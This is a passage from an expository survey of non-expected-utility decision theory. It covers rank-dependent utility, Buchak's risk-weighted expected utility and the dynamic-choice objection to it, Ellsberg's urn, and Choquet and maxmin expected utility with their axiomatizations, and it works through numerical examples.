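The preference reverses because the weight on ticket 1 changes. Tickets 2 to 11 rank at the top whichever act the person takes, and their combined weight is 0.01. Choosing five million over one million on these tickets gains 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, but it also loses a million on ticket 1, which lowers the act's value by that ticket's weight. In the choice between C and D, ticket 1 ranks above the 89 tickets that pay nothing, and its weight is 0.11² − 0.1² = 0.0021. In the choice between A and B, those 89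 tickets pay a million, so ticket 1 ranks last and its weight is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. The gain is larger than the first weight and smaller than the second. With this φ, any u(5m) between 1.21 and 2.99 produces the Allais choices.

### Quiggin's axioms and Yaari's dual theory

Quiggin's original axioms were more restrictive than the formula. He kept the independence axiom of expected utility only for even mixtures of lotteries, taken rank by rank. Suppose utility equals money, and compare two ways of mixing an even chance of 100 or 0 with a sure 50. The first replaces each lottery with its certainty equivalent, the sure sum a person finds equally good, and tosses a coin between the two sums. The second finds the certainty equivalent of an even chance of the best outcomes, 100 and 50, and that of an even chance of the worst outcomes, 0 and 50, and tosses a coin between those. The axiom requires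 the two results to be equally good. If φ(1/2) = 1/2, both are worth 50. If φ(1/2) = 1/4, the first is worth 31.25 and the second 25, which violates the axiom.

The axiom therefore forces φ(1/2) = 1/2, which rules out p². Data do not support the restriction either. According to Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, estimated curves cross the diagonal at about 1/3. Quiggin's proof also had a gap, because his dominance axiom was too weak to ensure that φ is increasing or that it never exceeds 1. Quiggin and Wakker (1994), in *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility*, repaired the proof by slightly modifying the axioms, and also gave axioms for the general rule, without the restriction at 1/2.

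Menahem Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, derived the rank-dependent formula with u(x) = x by replacing independence for mixtures of probabilities with independence for mixtures of payments. Under this axiom, if one act is at least as good as another, it remains so when the person averages the payments of each with those of a third act, best with best and worst with worst. His theory transforms probabilities and is linear in money, the reverse of expected utility. Galichon and Henry (2021), in *Dual Theory of Choice with Multivariate Risks*, extended Yaari's theory to outcomes that consist of several goods. Other economists found the rank-dependent form independently, some while studying inequality. Chew and Epstein (1989) call the wider family of such rules rank-linear utility.

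The dual theory and expected utility predict different choices of insurance. The person in the earlier example has 100 if well and 36 if ill, and falls ill with probability 1/4. With φ(p) = p² and linear utility, going without insurance is worth 36 + (3/4)² × 64 = 72. The person would pay up to 28 for full cover, although the average loss is 16 and the person with utility √x would pay only 19. Buying a fraction of the cover adds the same fraction of 28 to the value of 72, before subtracting the price, so the person buys full cover if it costs less than 28 and none if it costs more. The person with utility √x buys less than full cover as soon as its price rises above 16.

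The Allais calculation also changes if utility is linear, so that u(5m) is 5. With φ(p) = p², B is worth about 1.02 and the person prefers it to A. With φ(p) = p³, B is worth about 0.974, so the person prefers A, and still prefers D to C, at 0.005 against 0.0013.

### Pessimism and the value of money

Expected utility can represent only one reason for disliking risk, the curvature of u. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to an even chance of two cups or none. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first, but cares more about being sure of some coffee than about the chance of extra. Under expected utility, both must have a utility function that flattens after one cup.

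Rank-dependent utility distinguishes the two drinkers. If the first has u(0) = 0, u(1) = u(2) = 1 and untransformed probabilities, and the second has u(x) = x and φ(p) = p², both value the coin toss at 1/2 and the sure cup at 1. Offered an 80% chance of two cups in place of the sure cup, the first drinker values it at 0.8 and refuses, while the second values it at 0.64 × 2 = 1.28 and accepts.

The second drinker's φ is convex, rising slowly at first and then steeply. A given amount of probability therefore gets more weight the lower its outcome ranks, as ticket 1 did. This is pessimism, and in its extreme form φ(p) = 0 for every p below 1, so only the worst outcome counts. A concave φ expresses optimism, giving the same probability more weight the higher its outcome ranks. Both shapes are independent of whether extra money loses its value. Where probabilities are unknown, a capacity replaces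 φ, and its shape has the same meaning.

An observer can detect pessimism without knowing u. *Testing and Characterizing Properties of Nonadditive Measures through Violations of the Sure-Thing Principle* (Wakker 2001) shows how to do this with choices like those of Allais. The observer lowers the five million until the person is indifferent between C and D, then offers A and B with the same reduced prize. If the person now prefers A, ticket 1 has gained weight by dropping to the lowest rank. If the person never prefers B in such tests, for any events and prizes, including cases where a still worse outcome remains possible, the weighting is convex, given some technical conditions.

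The separation also solves a problem with expected utility. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that under expected utility, someone who would refuse, at any level of wealth, an even chance of losing 100 or winning 110 must also refuse an even chance of losing 1,000 or winning any sum. With linear utility and φ(1/2) = 1/4, the person values the small gamble at −47.5 and refuses it, but accepts the large one once the possible win exceeds 3,000.

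### Can it be rational to weight by rank?

Economists mostly offered these models as descriptions of how people choose. The philosopher Lara Buchak defended the rank-dependent formula as a standard of rationality in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013), calling it risk-weighted expected utility. She derives a person's probabilities from their preferences and writes r for φ. Buchak permits expected utility, the case r(p) = p, but denies that rationality requires it. Utilities measure how much a person values outcomes, and probabilities measure how likely the person thinks they are. Neither determines how far a chance of doing better should make up for a worse minimum, and Buchak holds that people may decide this for themselves. One can compare the question to dividing goods among one's possible future selves, where r(p) is the weight given to the luckiest fraction p.

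Richard Pettigrew replied that expected utility can accommodate such people if each outcome is described together with the act that leads to it. For example, with r(p) = p², an act whose outcomes have utilities 3, 5 and 6 and probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 has a value of 4.14. Multiplying each utility by its decision weight and dividing by its probability gives new utilities of 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, whose ordinary expectation is also 4.14. Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, a reply to Pettigrew and to Rachael Briggs, points out that the best outcome now has the lowest utility. Subtracting 5 from the original utilities changes no choice, but it turns the new ones into −3.4, 0 and 0.4. The best outcome then has the highest utility instead of the lowest, so it is hard to see what attitude these numbers could measure.

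The main objection concerns choices made one after another. Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, argues that people who violate the principle can end up following a plan that is worse in every state than another available plan. Buchak calls the person in such examples Rhoda. Suppose Rhoda has r(p) = p² and the utilities used above, and must choose between A and B. Before choosing, she may find out whether her ticket is among the first eleven. If she does, she also receives a small bonus whichever option she then chooses.

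If she learns that her ticket is among the first eleven, she will take B, because A gives her a certain million, worth 1, while B gives her five million with probability 10/11, worth (10/11)² × 1.5, or about 1.24. If she learns that it is not, A and B both pay a million. Accepting the information therefore leaves her with B plus the bonus. Today she values B at 0.9851 and A at 1, and the bonus is too small to close the gap, so she declines the information and the bonus and takes A. But accepting the information and then taking A whatever she learned would have given her A plus the bonus, which is better than A alone on every ticket. An expected-utility maximiser never has this problem. Unlike Savage's businessman, who bought the property because he would have bought it whoever won the election, Rhoda chooses A today even though she would take B on one answer and lose nothing by taking it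 on the other.

What she should do depends on how she plans. A naive chooser accepts the bonus intending to take A, then switches to B, which Buchak agrees is irrational. A sophisticated chooser predicts the switch and declines, as Rhoda did. A resolute chooser accepts the bonus, takes A as planned and avoids the loss.

Buchak's defence depends on which options Rhoda has. Sophisticated choice makes sense if a person is a series of selves, each of which controls only what it does at its own time. No such self can choose "accept the information and then take A", any more than one person can choose for another. Two rational people can each do their best and both end up worse off than they might have, which is unfortunate but does not make either of them irrational. If instead the agent is the whole person over time, that plan is available, and a resolute Rhoda carries it out. Briggs answers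 that the plan is available because Rhoda can take each step at its time, even if she can never take them all at once.

The defence shows that Rhoda is not inconsistent at any one time, but both versions of it have a drawback. The sophisticated Rhoda turns down free information and a bonus to stop herself from acting on what she would learn. The resolute Rhoda has to take the million when she would rather gamble for five million, and her only reason is her earlier plan. Anyone who thinks a past plan is no reason to act against present preferences will find resolute choice hard to accept.

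Even in a single choice, rank dependence can also violate the betweenness axiom, which requires that someone indifferent between two options is also indifferent to randomising between them. *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) defends this axiom. With linear utility and r(p) = p², Rhoda values a sure 25 and an even chance of 100 or 0 equally. She values a coin toss between these two options at only 18.75, so she would pay to avoid leaving the choice to the coin.

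Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, develop a difficulty that Savage's small worlds already suggested. A million is itself a gamble over the lives it might make possible, so act A is not really certain. They argue that once this is taken into account, the theory has difficulty accounting for the usual Allais choices. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that a rational person evaluates long courses of action, not isolated gambles, and that the theory then recommends almost the same choices as expected utility. For example, Rhoda values one even chance of 2 or 0 at 0.5, half its average. If she treats 100 independent gambles of this kind as a single act, she values it at about 94, because the total will probably be close to 100. She stays as pessimistic as before only if she considers the gambles one at a time, and it is unclear why the way she divides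 up her decisions should matter so much.

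## Choquet expected utility and the Ellsberg choices, 1961 to 1992

Rank-dependent utility transforms probabilities, so it still assumes that the person has some. The economist Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), described choices that no probability can explain, with or without a transformation. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion the person does not know. The person will draw one ball at random, and chooses between acts I and II and then between acts III and IV:

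| Act | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| II | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| III | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| IV | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Ellsberg found that people most often chose I over II and IV over III. Suppose these choices came from SEU with probabilities p(R), p(B) and p(Y). Every act pays either 100 or 0, so the person prefers whichever act gives the higher probability of 100. I ≻ II then means that

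p(R) > p(B),

and IV ≻ III means that p(B) + p(Y) > p(R) + p(Y), or

p(B) > p(R).

No probability satisfies both inequalities, whatever the utility function, as long as 100 is better than 0. Transforming the probabilities with an increasing function φ does not help, because φ preserves their order. φ(p(R)) > φ(p(B)) still implies p(R) > p(B), and the choice of IV still implies the opposite. The choices violate the sure-thing principle because the two pairs differ only on yellow, where I and II both pay 0 and III and IV both pay 100.

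Ellsberg also described a version with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on either colour from the known urn. Probabilities cannot explain this preference, because red and black in the unknown urn would each need a probability below 1/2, and the two must add up to 1. Showing people a sample of one red and one black ball from the unknown urn changed little. Many people still chose to bet on red from the known urn when it held 49 red balls and 51 black, so the preference does more than break ties.

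Ellsberg gathered these answers informally, though John Chipman had found much the same in an experiment. Ellsberg was more interested in how people reacted once they saw that their choices conflicted with the axioms. Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu kept to the axioms. Howard Raiffa was inclined to violate them and felt guilty. Others thought it over and stood by their choices, including Savage, "when last tested by me", as Ellsberg put it. Savage had defended his axioms as rules that people would want to follow on reflection, so choices that people stand by after reflection are harder to dismiss than slips.

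Ellsberg argued that people care about how good their information is as well as what probabilities it suggests. He called information ambiguous when it is so scanty, unreliable or conflicting that a person has little confidence in any one estimate of the probabilities. The person facing the urn is not completely ignorant, since a third of the balls are certainly red. A rule for complete ignorance that considers only the best and worst outcomes cannot explain the choices either, because those outcomes are the same for all four acts and the person would be indifferent in both pairs.

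### Capacities and the Choquet integral

A capacity ν can describe such a person, because its weights for events need not add up. The empty event has weight 0 and the whole state space has weight 1. Barnett and Ding, in *Expected Utility Maximization Under Weakened Assumptions Consistent with Behavioral Economics* (2024), fit the urn with

ν(R) = 1/3, ν(B) = ν(Y) = 1/6, ν(R∪B) = ν(R∪Y) = 1/2, ν(B∪Y) = 2/3.

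The person knows the chances of red and of "black or yellow", and each event's weight equals its chance. Black alone has half the weight it would have if the person thought the three colours equally likely.

It is less obvious how to average utilities with such weights. Multiplying the utility of each outcome by the weight of the event on which it occurs fails for the same reason as Handa's rule. Gilboa (1987), in *Expected Utility with Purely Subjective Non-Additive Probabilities*, points out that simple definitions of this kind violate monotonicity or continuity. He instead uses an integral that the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in the 1950s. David Schmeidler had already brought this integral into decision theory in work first circulated in 1982 and later published as *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989). Schmeidler derived the rule from an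 independence axiom that applies only to comonotonic acts, and Gilboa derived it in Savage's framework, without lotteries.

The rule has the same two forms as rank-dependent utility, with ν(A_i) in place of φ(p₁ + … + p_i). Here A_i is the event that the act f gives x_i or something better. In layers of utility, the rule is

CEU(f) = u(x_n) + Σ ν(A_i) × (u(x_i) − u(x_{i+1})),

where the sum runs over all outcomes except the worst. The person is certain of u(x_n), and each further step in utility counts in proportion to the weight of the event on which the person gets at least that much. Collecting the terms for each u(x_i), with A₀ as the empty event, gives the same value as a sum of utilities multiplied by decision weights:

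CEU(f) = Σ [ν(A_i) − ν(A_{i−1})] u(x_i).

Take an act that pays 90 on black, 60 on red and 30 on yellow, and let utility equal money. In layers, its value is

30 + ν(R∪B) × 30 + ν(B) × 30 = 30 + 15 + 5 = 50.

The decision weights are 1/6 for black, 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3 for red and 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 for yellow, which gives 15 + 20 + 15 = 50 again. SEU with three equal probabilities would give 60. With this capacity, red has the decision weight 1/3 wherever it ranks, while whichever of black and yellow has the better outcome has 1/6 and the other has 1/2. Swapping the payments on black and yellow therefore leaves the value at 50.

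The four Ellsberg acts are worth 33⅓, 16⅔, 50 and 66⅔, so I ranks above II and IV above III. When yellow pays nothing, a prize on black adds only ν(B) = 1/6 of the prize. When yellow also pays 100, a prize on black adds ν(B∪Y) − ν(Y) = 1/2, because it completes an event of known probability. A prize on red adds 1/3 in both cases. The common payment on yellow therefore affects the choice, which violates the sure-thing principle. Gilboa summarises the urn by saying that people's assessment of an event is not "context-free". Any capacity with ν(R) > ν(B) and ν(B∪Y) > ν(R∪Y) produces these choices, so they do not fix ν(B) at 1/6.

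### Convexity, the core and the lowest expected utility

A capacity is convex if, for all events A and B,

ν(A∪B) + ν(A∩B) ≥ ν(A) + ν(B).

Convexity means that a state adds at least as much weight to a larger event as to a smaller one inside it. In the urn, for example, black adds 1/6 to the empty event and 1/2 to yellow, and the capacity meets the condition for every pair of events. The capacity φ(p) is convex whenever φ is, so convexity extends the idea of pessimism to events without known probabilities.

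The core of a capacity is the set of probabilities p with p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A. In the urn, p(R) must be at least 1/3 and p(B∪Y) at least 2/3. These two must add up to 1, so p(R) is exactly 1/3. Since p(B) and p(Y) must each be at least 1/6 and add up to 2/3, p(B) lies between 1/6 and 1/2. The conditions on "red or black" and "red or yellow" then hold automatically. The core therefore contains the probabilities of every urn with 30 red balls and between 15 and 45 black ones.

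For a convex capacity, the Choquet integral of an act is its lowest expected utility over the core. With finitely many states, the proof has two steps:

- Replace ν by any p from the core in the layer formula. The steps in utility are all positive and p(A_i) ≥ ν(A_i), so the total cannot fall. No probability in the core therefore gives the act an expected utility below its Choquet integral.
- One probability in the core gives exactly the Choquet integral. Rank the states s₁, s₂, … from the best outcome to the worst, and let q be the decision weights, so that q(s_i) is the weight that s_i adds to the states ranked above it. These weights add up to 1, and the expected utility under q is the Choquet integral. For any event A, convexity implies that each s_i in A adds at least as much to all the states above it as to those of them that belong to A. The latter additions sum to ν(A), so q(A) ≥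 ν(A), and q is in the core.

The act that pays 90 on black, 60 on red and 30 on yellow has expected utility 40 + 60p(B) when p(R) = 1/3. Its lowest expected utility over the core is 50, at p(B) = 1/6.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which they published in 1989, made this lowest value the starting point. In their account, a person with too little information to settle on one probability takes a set C of probabilities into account. Maxmin expected utility then ranks acts by

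min Σ p(s)u(f(s)), over all p in C.

Gilboa and Schmeidler use Anscombe and Aumann's acts and weaken the independence axiom to cover only mixtures with constant acts. If the person prefers f to g, mixing both in the same proportion with the same constant act must preserve that preference. Such a mixture cannot offset the bad states of one act with the good states of another, so it gives the person no reason to reverse the preference. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which requires a mixture of two equally good acts to be at least as good as either. Together with the usual axioms, these conditions hold exactly when the person follows the maxmin rule. They also prove that preferences determine the set C uniquely, provided that it is closed and convex and that the person is not indifferent between all acts.

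If C contains every possible urn, from no black balls to 60, the four Ellsberg acts are worth 33⅓, 0, 33⅓ and 66⅔. This gives the usual choices, but the person would pay nothing for a bet on black. C can instead be the core, a smaller set in which the probability of black lies between 1/6 and 1/2. The bet on black is then worth 16⅔, and the rule agrees with the Choquet integral for every act.

Gilboa and Schmeidler note that not every set of probabilities is the core of a capacity. Suppose another urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, each colour making up between 20% and 40% of the total, and the rest are yellow. An act pays 100 on red, 50 on yellow and 0 on black. Its average payment is 50 whatever the proportions, so with linear utility the maxmin rule values it at 50. The lowest probability is 0.2 for red and 0.6 for "red or yellow", and a Choquet integral with these weights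 gives 0.6 × 50 + 0.2 × 50 = 40. A capacity can set a lower bound on the probability of each event, but it cannot express the fact that red and black are equally likely.

This limitation matters when people can toss a coin. Someone who bets on black after heads and on yellow after tails wins with probability 1/3 whatever Ellsberg's urn contains. Ellsberg noted that people could use this strategy in some of Raiffa's experiments with students, and that it might change their choices. If the coin is fair and independent of the urn, "heads and black" is as likely as "tails and black". Peter Klibanoff, in *Stochastically independent randomization and uncertainty aversion* (2001), proved that in Savage's framework an uncertainty-averse CEU maximiser who treats a coin as independent in this way must follow expected utility. Maxmin expected utility allows a person to be uncertainty-averse and still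 treat the coin as independent, so it suits models in which people can randomise.

### The kink at constant acts

Return to the states "well" and "ill", with linear utility, ν(well) = 0.3 and ν(ill) = 0.4. The value of (x, y), which pays x if well and y if ill, is

- 0.3x + 0.7y when x ≥ y;
- 0.6x + 0.4y when x ≤ y.

The core contains every probability of being well from 0.3 to 0.6, and the person evaluates each act using whichever end of that range gives it the lower expected utility. The person switches from one end to the other at constant acts, so their indifference curves have a kink there.

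Suppose one unit of money payable if well costs r times as much as one unit payable if ill. Starting from equal payments, the person can give up r units if ill for one more unit if well. This adds 0.3 to the act's value and subtracts 0.7r, so it is not worth doing when r is at least 3/7. Giving up one unit if well for r more units if ill subtracts 0.6 and adds 0.4r, so it is not worth doing when r is at most 3/2. The person therefore chooses full insurance at every price ratio between 3/7 and 3/2. At r = 1, for example, someone with 100 if well and 36 if ill gives up 32 if well for 32 more if ill and has 68 in both states. This raises the act's value from 55.2 to 68.

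Under SEU with a smooth, strictly concave utility function, a person chooses exactly equal payments at only one price ratio, p(well)/p(ill). Such curvature would not move the bounds of 3/7 and 3/2 for the person with the capacity, because near a payment of c in both states, small gains and losses are all multiplied by the same marginal utility u′(c), which cancels.

Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, applied this idea to investment. Suppose an asset pays 10 if the person is well and nothing if the person is ill, and the person starts with the same wealth in both states. Buying it is worthwhile only below a price of 0.3 × 10 = 3. A person who sells it short receives the price now and pays 10 if well. The Choquet integral of −10 if well and 0 if ill is −10 + 0.4 × 10 = −6, so selling is worthwhile only above a price of 6. Between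 3 and 6 the person neither buys nor sells. The gap of 3 is ten times the amount by which the weights, 0.3 and 0.4, fall short of 1. These limits match the bounds on the price ratio, because an asset that pays 10 if ill is priced at 7 when this one is priced at 3, and at 4 when this one is priced at 6.

Dow and Werlang contrast this with expected utility, under which the investor stays out at exactly one price. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1965 that an expected-utility investor buys some of an asset when its price is below its expected value and sells it short when the price is above, regardless of risk aversion. Risk aversion determines only how much the investor trades. De Giorgi and Mahmoud (2016), in *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice*, explain that the two limits likewise do not depend on attitudes to risk. In the example, the capacity alone determines them.

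A person whose weights are non-additive can avoid certain loss by asking more to sell an asset short than they would pay to buy it. At the same prices as before, the person would pay up to 3 for the asset that pays if well and up to 4 for the one that pays if ill, or 7 in all for a pair that is certain to pay 10. De Finetti's argument that such betting rates expose a person to certain loss assumes that the person will take either side of a bet at the same price. This person will sell the two assets short only for at least 6 and 7, or 13 in all. Every trade the person accepts has an expected value of at least zero under every probability in the core, so no set of these trades can lead to a certain loss. If the two assets are offered together, the person will pay up to 10 for them.

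The person is reluctant to leave certainty, but not reluctant to change in general. Someone who already has 100 if well and 36 if ill values small trades exactly as an SEU maximiser with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 would, and declines to trade at only one price. With more than two states there are other kinks, such as the one in the urn wherever black and yellow pay the same.

### Belief and attitude

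Schmeidler's title presents ν as a subjective probability, as though the person thought black had a likelihood of 1/6. Ellsberg had already interpreted such weights differently. In his rule, the person has a best estimate of the probabilities, a set of other probabilities that still seem reasonable, and a degree of confidence ρ in the estimate, between 0 and 1. The value of an act is

ρ × (expected utility under the estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected utility over the set).

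Ellsberg describes this person as conservative, not pessimistic. The person acts as though the worst were somewhat more likely than the best estimate implies, without actually expecting it. A defender of Savage's axioms might object that the estimate already takes the bad possibilities into account, so the rule counts them twice. Ellsberg answers that an estimate may rest on very little evidence. Someone who distrusts it can sensibly prefer acts whose expected value would change little if it were wrong.

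Suppose the estimate is 1/3 for each colour, the set contains every possible urn, and ρ is 1/2. Black then has the weight 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/6, and "red or black" has 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/2. The weights of the other events also match the urn capacity, and Ellsberg's rule gives every act on the urn the same value as the Choquet integral. So does the maxmin rule with the probability of black between 1/6 and 1/2. A moderately cautious person who considers every urn possible therefore makes the same choices among acts as someone who considers only urns with 15 to 45 black balls and judges each act by the worst of them. An observer who knows the whole capacity cannot tell which of the two it belongs to.

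Ellsberg expected ρ to rise with the size of a sample. If it rises to 3/4 while the estimate stays the same, the weight of black becomes 1/4, and the person still prefers red but is closer to indifference. Equivalently, the range for black narrows from [1/6, 1/2] to [1/4, 5/12].

A capacity can also fail to add up when the person knows every probability. With φ(p) = p², each side of a fair coin has weight 1/4, even though the person knows its probability is 1/2. In 1990 Wakker interpreted such weights as pessimism, which is an attitude rather than a belief. With only two states, an observer can never rule out this explanation. The person with weights 0.3 and 0.4 may know that the chance of illness is 0.55 and have a φ with φ(0.45) = 0.3 and φ(0.55) = 0.4. Doing nothing at prices between 3 and 6 would then have nothing to do with missing information.

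The three-colour urn is more informative than a two-state example, because no single φ fits the usual choices. But Klaus Nehring (2016) points out that these choices might still reflect different attitudes to risk for different sources of uncertainty, rather than a response to ambiguity. A person could think the three colours equally likely and be more pessimistic when betting on black than when betting on red. William Fellner, writing in the same journal issue as Ellsberg, proposed first measuring a person's utilities and probabilities where the chances are clear, then using them to calibrate choices where they are not. This procedure can separate the attitude to known chances from the rest of the capacity, but it does not determine how much of the rest is belief about the urn and how much is dislike of not knowing.

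In Schmeidler's framework, Anscombe and Aumann's lotteries satisfy expected utility, so the person does not transform known chances, and any failure of additivity must come from the states. A CEU maximiser's capacity is then convex exactly when the person is uncertainty-averse, in the sense of liking mixtures of equally good acts. Epstein (1999) observes that economists carried this definition over to Savage's framework, which has no such lotteries, and he proposes another. Without the lotteries, a person can have a convex capacity without disliking unknown chances, or dislike them without having a convex capacity. The capacity p², where p is the known probability, is convex even though the person knows all the chances. Weights of 0.4 for red, 0.3 each for black and yellow, 0.5 each for "red or black" and "red or yellow", and 0.65 for "black or yellow" produce both Ellsberg choices, but they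 are not convex, because 0.5 is less than 0.4 + 0.3.

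## What the axioms say, and when Choquet models reduce to simpler ones, 1982 to 2025

Because CEU can give every event its own weight, it can fit many choices, including Ellsberg's. Judging it therefore requires knowing which patterns of choice it excludes. Schmeidler showed that a CEU maximiser satisfies all of Anscombe and Aumann's axioms except independence, which is guaranteed only for acts whose outcomes never rank two states in opposite orders.

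Two acts f and g are comonotonic if there are no two states s and t with f(s) ≻ f(t) and g(s) ≺ g(t). As before, (x, y) is the act that pays x if well and y if ill. Going without insurance gives (100, 36), and half cover at half the premium gives (92, 60). These acts are comonotonic because both pay more if well. The acts (100, 36) and (36, 100) are not, because they rank the two states in opposite orders. A constant act ranks no state above another, so it is comonotonic with every act. Comonotonicity is therefore not transitive, since (100, 36) and (36, 100) are each comonotonic with (84, 84) but not with each other.

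### Why hedging matters

Independence requires that mixing two acts with the same third act never changes the preference between them. In Ellsberg's urn, suppose the capacity gives black and yellow a weight of 1/6 each and "black or yellow" a weight of 2/3. With linear utility, a prize of 100 on black and a prize of 100 on yellow are both worth 16⅔. Mixing the bet on yellow half and half with itself leaves it unchanged. Mixing the bet on black half and half with the bet on yellow gives an even chance of 100 if the ball is black or yellow, so the person wins with probability 1/3 however many of the balls are black rather than yellow. Independence requires the two results to be equally good, but under the Choquet integral the second is worth 2/3 × 50 = 33⅓, twice as much as the first.

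Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, give a similar example and explain it by hedging. Mixing the bet on black with the bet on yellow offsets the uncertainty of the bet on black, but mixing the bet on yellow with itself offsets nothing. An axiom that treats both mixtures alike therefore ignores a difference that matters to someone who dislikes unknown chances.

They also show that Ellsberg's usual choices violate independence. An equal mixture of a bet on red and a bet on yellow is the same act as an equal mixture of a bet on "red or yellow" and nothing, and the same holds with black in place of red. Independence therefore requires a person who prefers red to black to prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", but most people choose the reverse. Bets on different colours are not comonotonic, so an axiom that covers only comonotonic acts does not forbid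 these choices.

### Schmeidler's theorem

Schmeidler's axiom is comonotonic independence. For any acts f, g and h of which every two are comonotonic, and any α strictly between 0 and 1,

f ≻ g implies αf + (1 − α)h ≻ αg + (1 − α)h.

The remaining axioms are completeness, transitivity, continuity, monotonicity and at least one strict preference, as in Anscombe and Aumann's theorem. Schmeidler proved that all the axioms hold exactly when the person ranks acts by the Choquet integral of u(f(s)) with respect to a capacity ν, where u(f(s)) is the expected utility of the lottery that f gives in state s. The capacity is unique, and u is unique up to scale and origin.

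The proof first measures utility on constant acts and then uses it to measure everything else.

- All constant acts are comonotonic with one another, so on them the axiom is ordinary independence. The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern then gives a utility u for lotteries.
- Every act f is as good as some constant act x. Let I(f) be the utility of x. By monotonicity, I(f) depends only on the utilities that f yields in the different states.
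- Suppose f and h are comonotonic, f is as good as the constant act x, and h is as good as the constant act y. Because x and y are comonotonic with everything, the person can replace f by x and h by y in any mixture of f and h without making it better or worse. The value of the mixture is therefore αI(f) + (1 − α)I(h). After rescaling, this means that I adds up over comonotonic acts.
- Let ν(A) be the value of an act with utility 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. Any act with finitely many outcomes is a stack of such bets. With linear utility, the act that pays 90 on black, 60 on red and 30 on yellow is 30 for certain, plus 30 on "red or black", plus 30 on black. Each event in the stack contains the next, so the bets are comonotonic and their values add up to 30 + 30ν(R∪B) + 30ν(B), which is the Choquet integral.

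*A note on comonotonic additivity* (2009) isolates the last step, characterising additivity over comonotonic acts as additivity over such chains of events. Black and yellow do not form a chain, since neither contains the other, so the proof does not imply that ν(B∪Y) equals ν(B) + ν(Y).

Monotonicity makes the utility function the same in every state, for the same reason as in Anscombe and Aumann's theorem. In *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, Schmeidler explicitly equates "monotonic" with "state independent". He relaxed the additivity of the weights but kept this assumption in full.

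### Savage's setting

Schmeidler's theorem assumes that people evaluate lotteries with known chances by expected utility, so it excludes Allais's choices. Allowing non-additive weights for known chances too requires a derivation without lotteries, which Gilboa gave in 1987. He found that almost none of Savage's intermediate results carried over, and he could not use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem either.

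His main axiom, P2*, concerns improvements. Suppose that

(x on A; f elsewhere) ~ (x on B; f′ elsewhere), but (y on A; f elsewhere) ≽ (y on B; f′ elsewhere),

where y is better than x and ~ means "as good as". Raising x to y then counts at least as much on A as on B. P2* requires that this order never reverses. For any other improvement, from x′ to y′, and any other acts h and h′ for which the starting points are equally good, raising x′ to y′ must also count at least as much on A as on B. The requirement applies only if the four acts that involve A are comonotonic with one another, and likewise the four that involve B. Gilboa notes that without this proviso, and for acts with finitely many outcomes, P2* is equivalent to Savage's P2 and P4 together.

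Three further changes show how non-additive weights differ from probabilities:

- Savage's P3 implies that adding an event that counts for something to a disjoint event always makes a bet better. Under a capacity it may not. If φ(p) = 2p up to p = 1/2 and φ(p) = 1 from there on, an event of probability 1/2 already has weight 1, and enlarging it adds nothing. Gilboa keeps only the part of P3 that says a better outcome never makes an act worse.
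- Savage needed two outcomes of different value, and Gilboa needs three. With two, every act is a bet, and squaring all the weights leaves the ranking of bets unchanged, so preferences cannot fix ν. With a middle outcome, the person in effect compares sums of weights, and squaring does not preserve the order of sums.
- Savage's richness condition P6 is too weak without additivity. Gilboa replaces it with two conditions, which ensure that ν takes every value between the weights of any event and a larger one, and that no one can improve an act by equally weighty steps for ever.

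These axioms, with a version of P7, hold exactly when preferences follow CEU with a bounded utility function and a capacity of this kind. The capacity is unique, and the utility is unique up to scale and origin.

P2* is also the axiom that gives every state the same utility function. For the person whose treatment costs 20, going from 0 to 20 counts more in the state "ill", while going from 20 to 100 counts more in the state "well". P2* rules out this pattern.

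### Matching events with known chances

Sarin and Wakker's *A Simple Axiomatization of Nonadditive Expected Utility* (1992) keeps Savage's acts but assumes that some events are unambiguous, such as the results of a roulette spin, and that the person gives these events additive probabilities. Its main axiom, cumulative dominance, requires f ≽ g whenever, for every outcome x, the person likes betting on "f gives x or better" at least as much as betting on "g gives x or better".

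Cumulative dominance lets any act be evaluated through an equally good act on the wheel. Suppose an urn act pays 90 on black, 60 on red and 30 on yellow. Suppose also that the person is indifferent between betting on black and betting on a wheel event with chance 1/6, and between betting on "red or black" and betting on a wheel event with chance 1/2. The matching wheel act pays 90 with chance 1/6, 60 with chance 1/3 and 30 with chance 1/2. For every payment level, the person is indifferent between betting that the urn act pays at least that much and betting that the wheel act does. The axiom then applies in both directions, so the two acts are equally good. With linear utility, the wheel act has an expected value of 50, the same as the Choquet integral of the urn act.

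The matched chances are the capacity, and the differences between them are the decision weights. A modified version of cumulative dominance reduces the model to SEU. Both versions assume that the person values 90 on the wheel as much as 90 on black, because they compare only the events on which the two acts pay at least each amount.

### Measuring utility by tradeoffs

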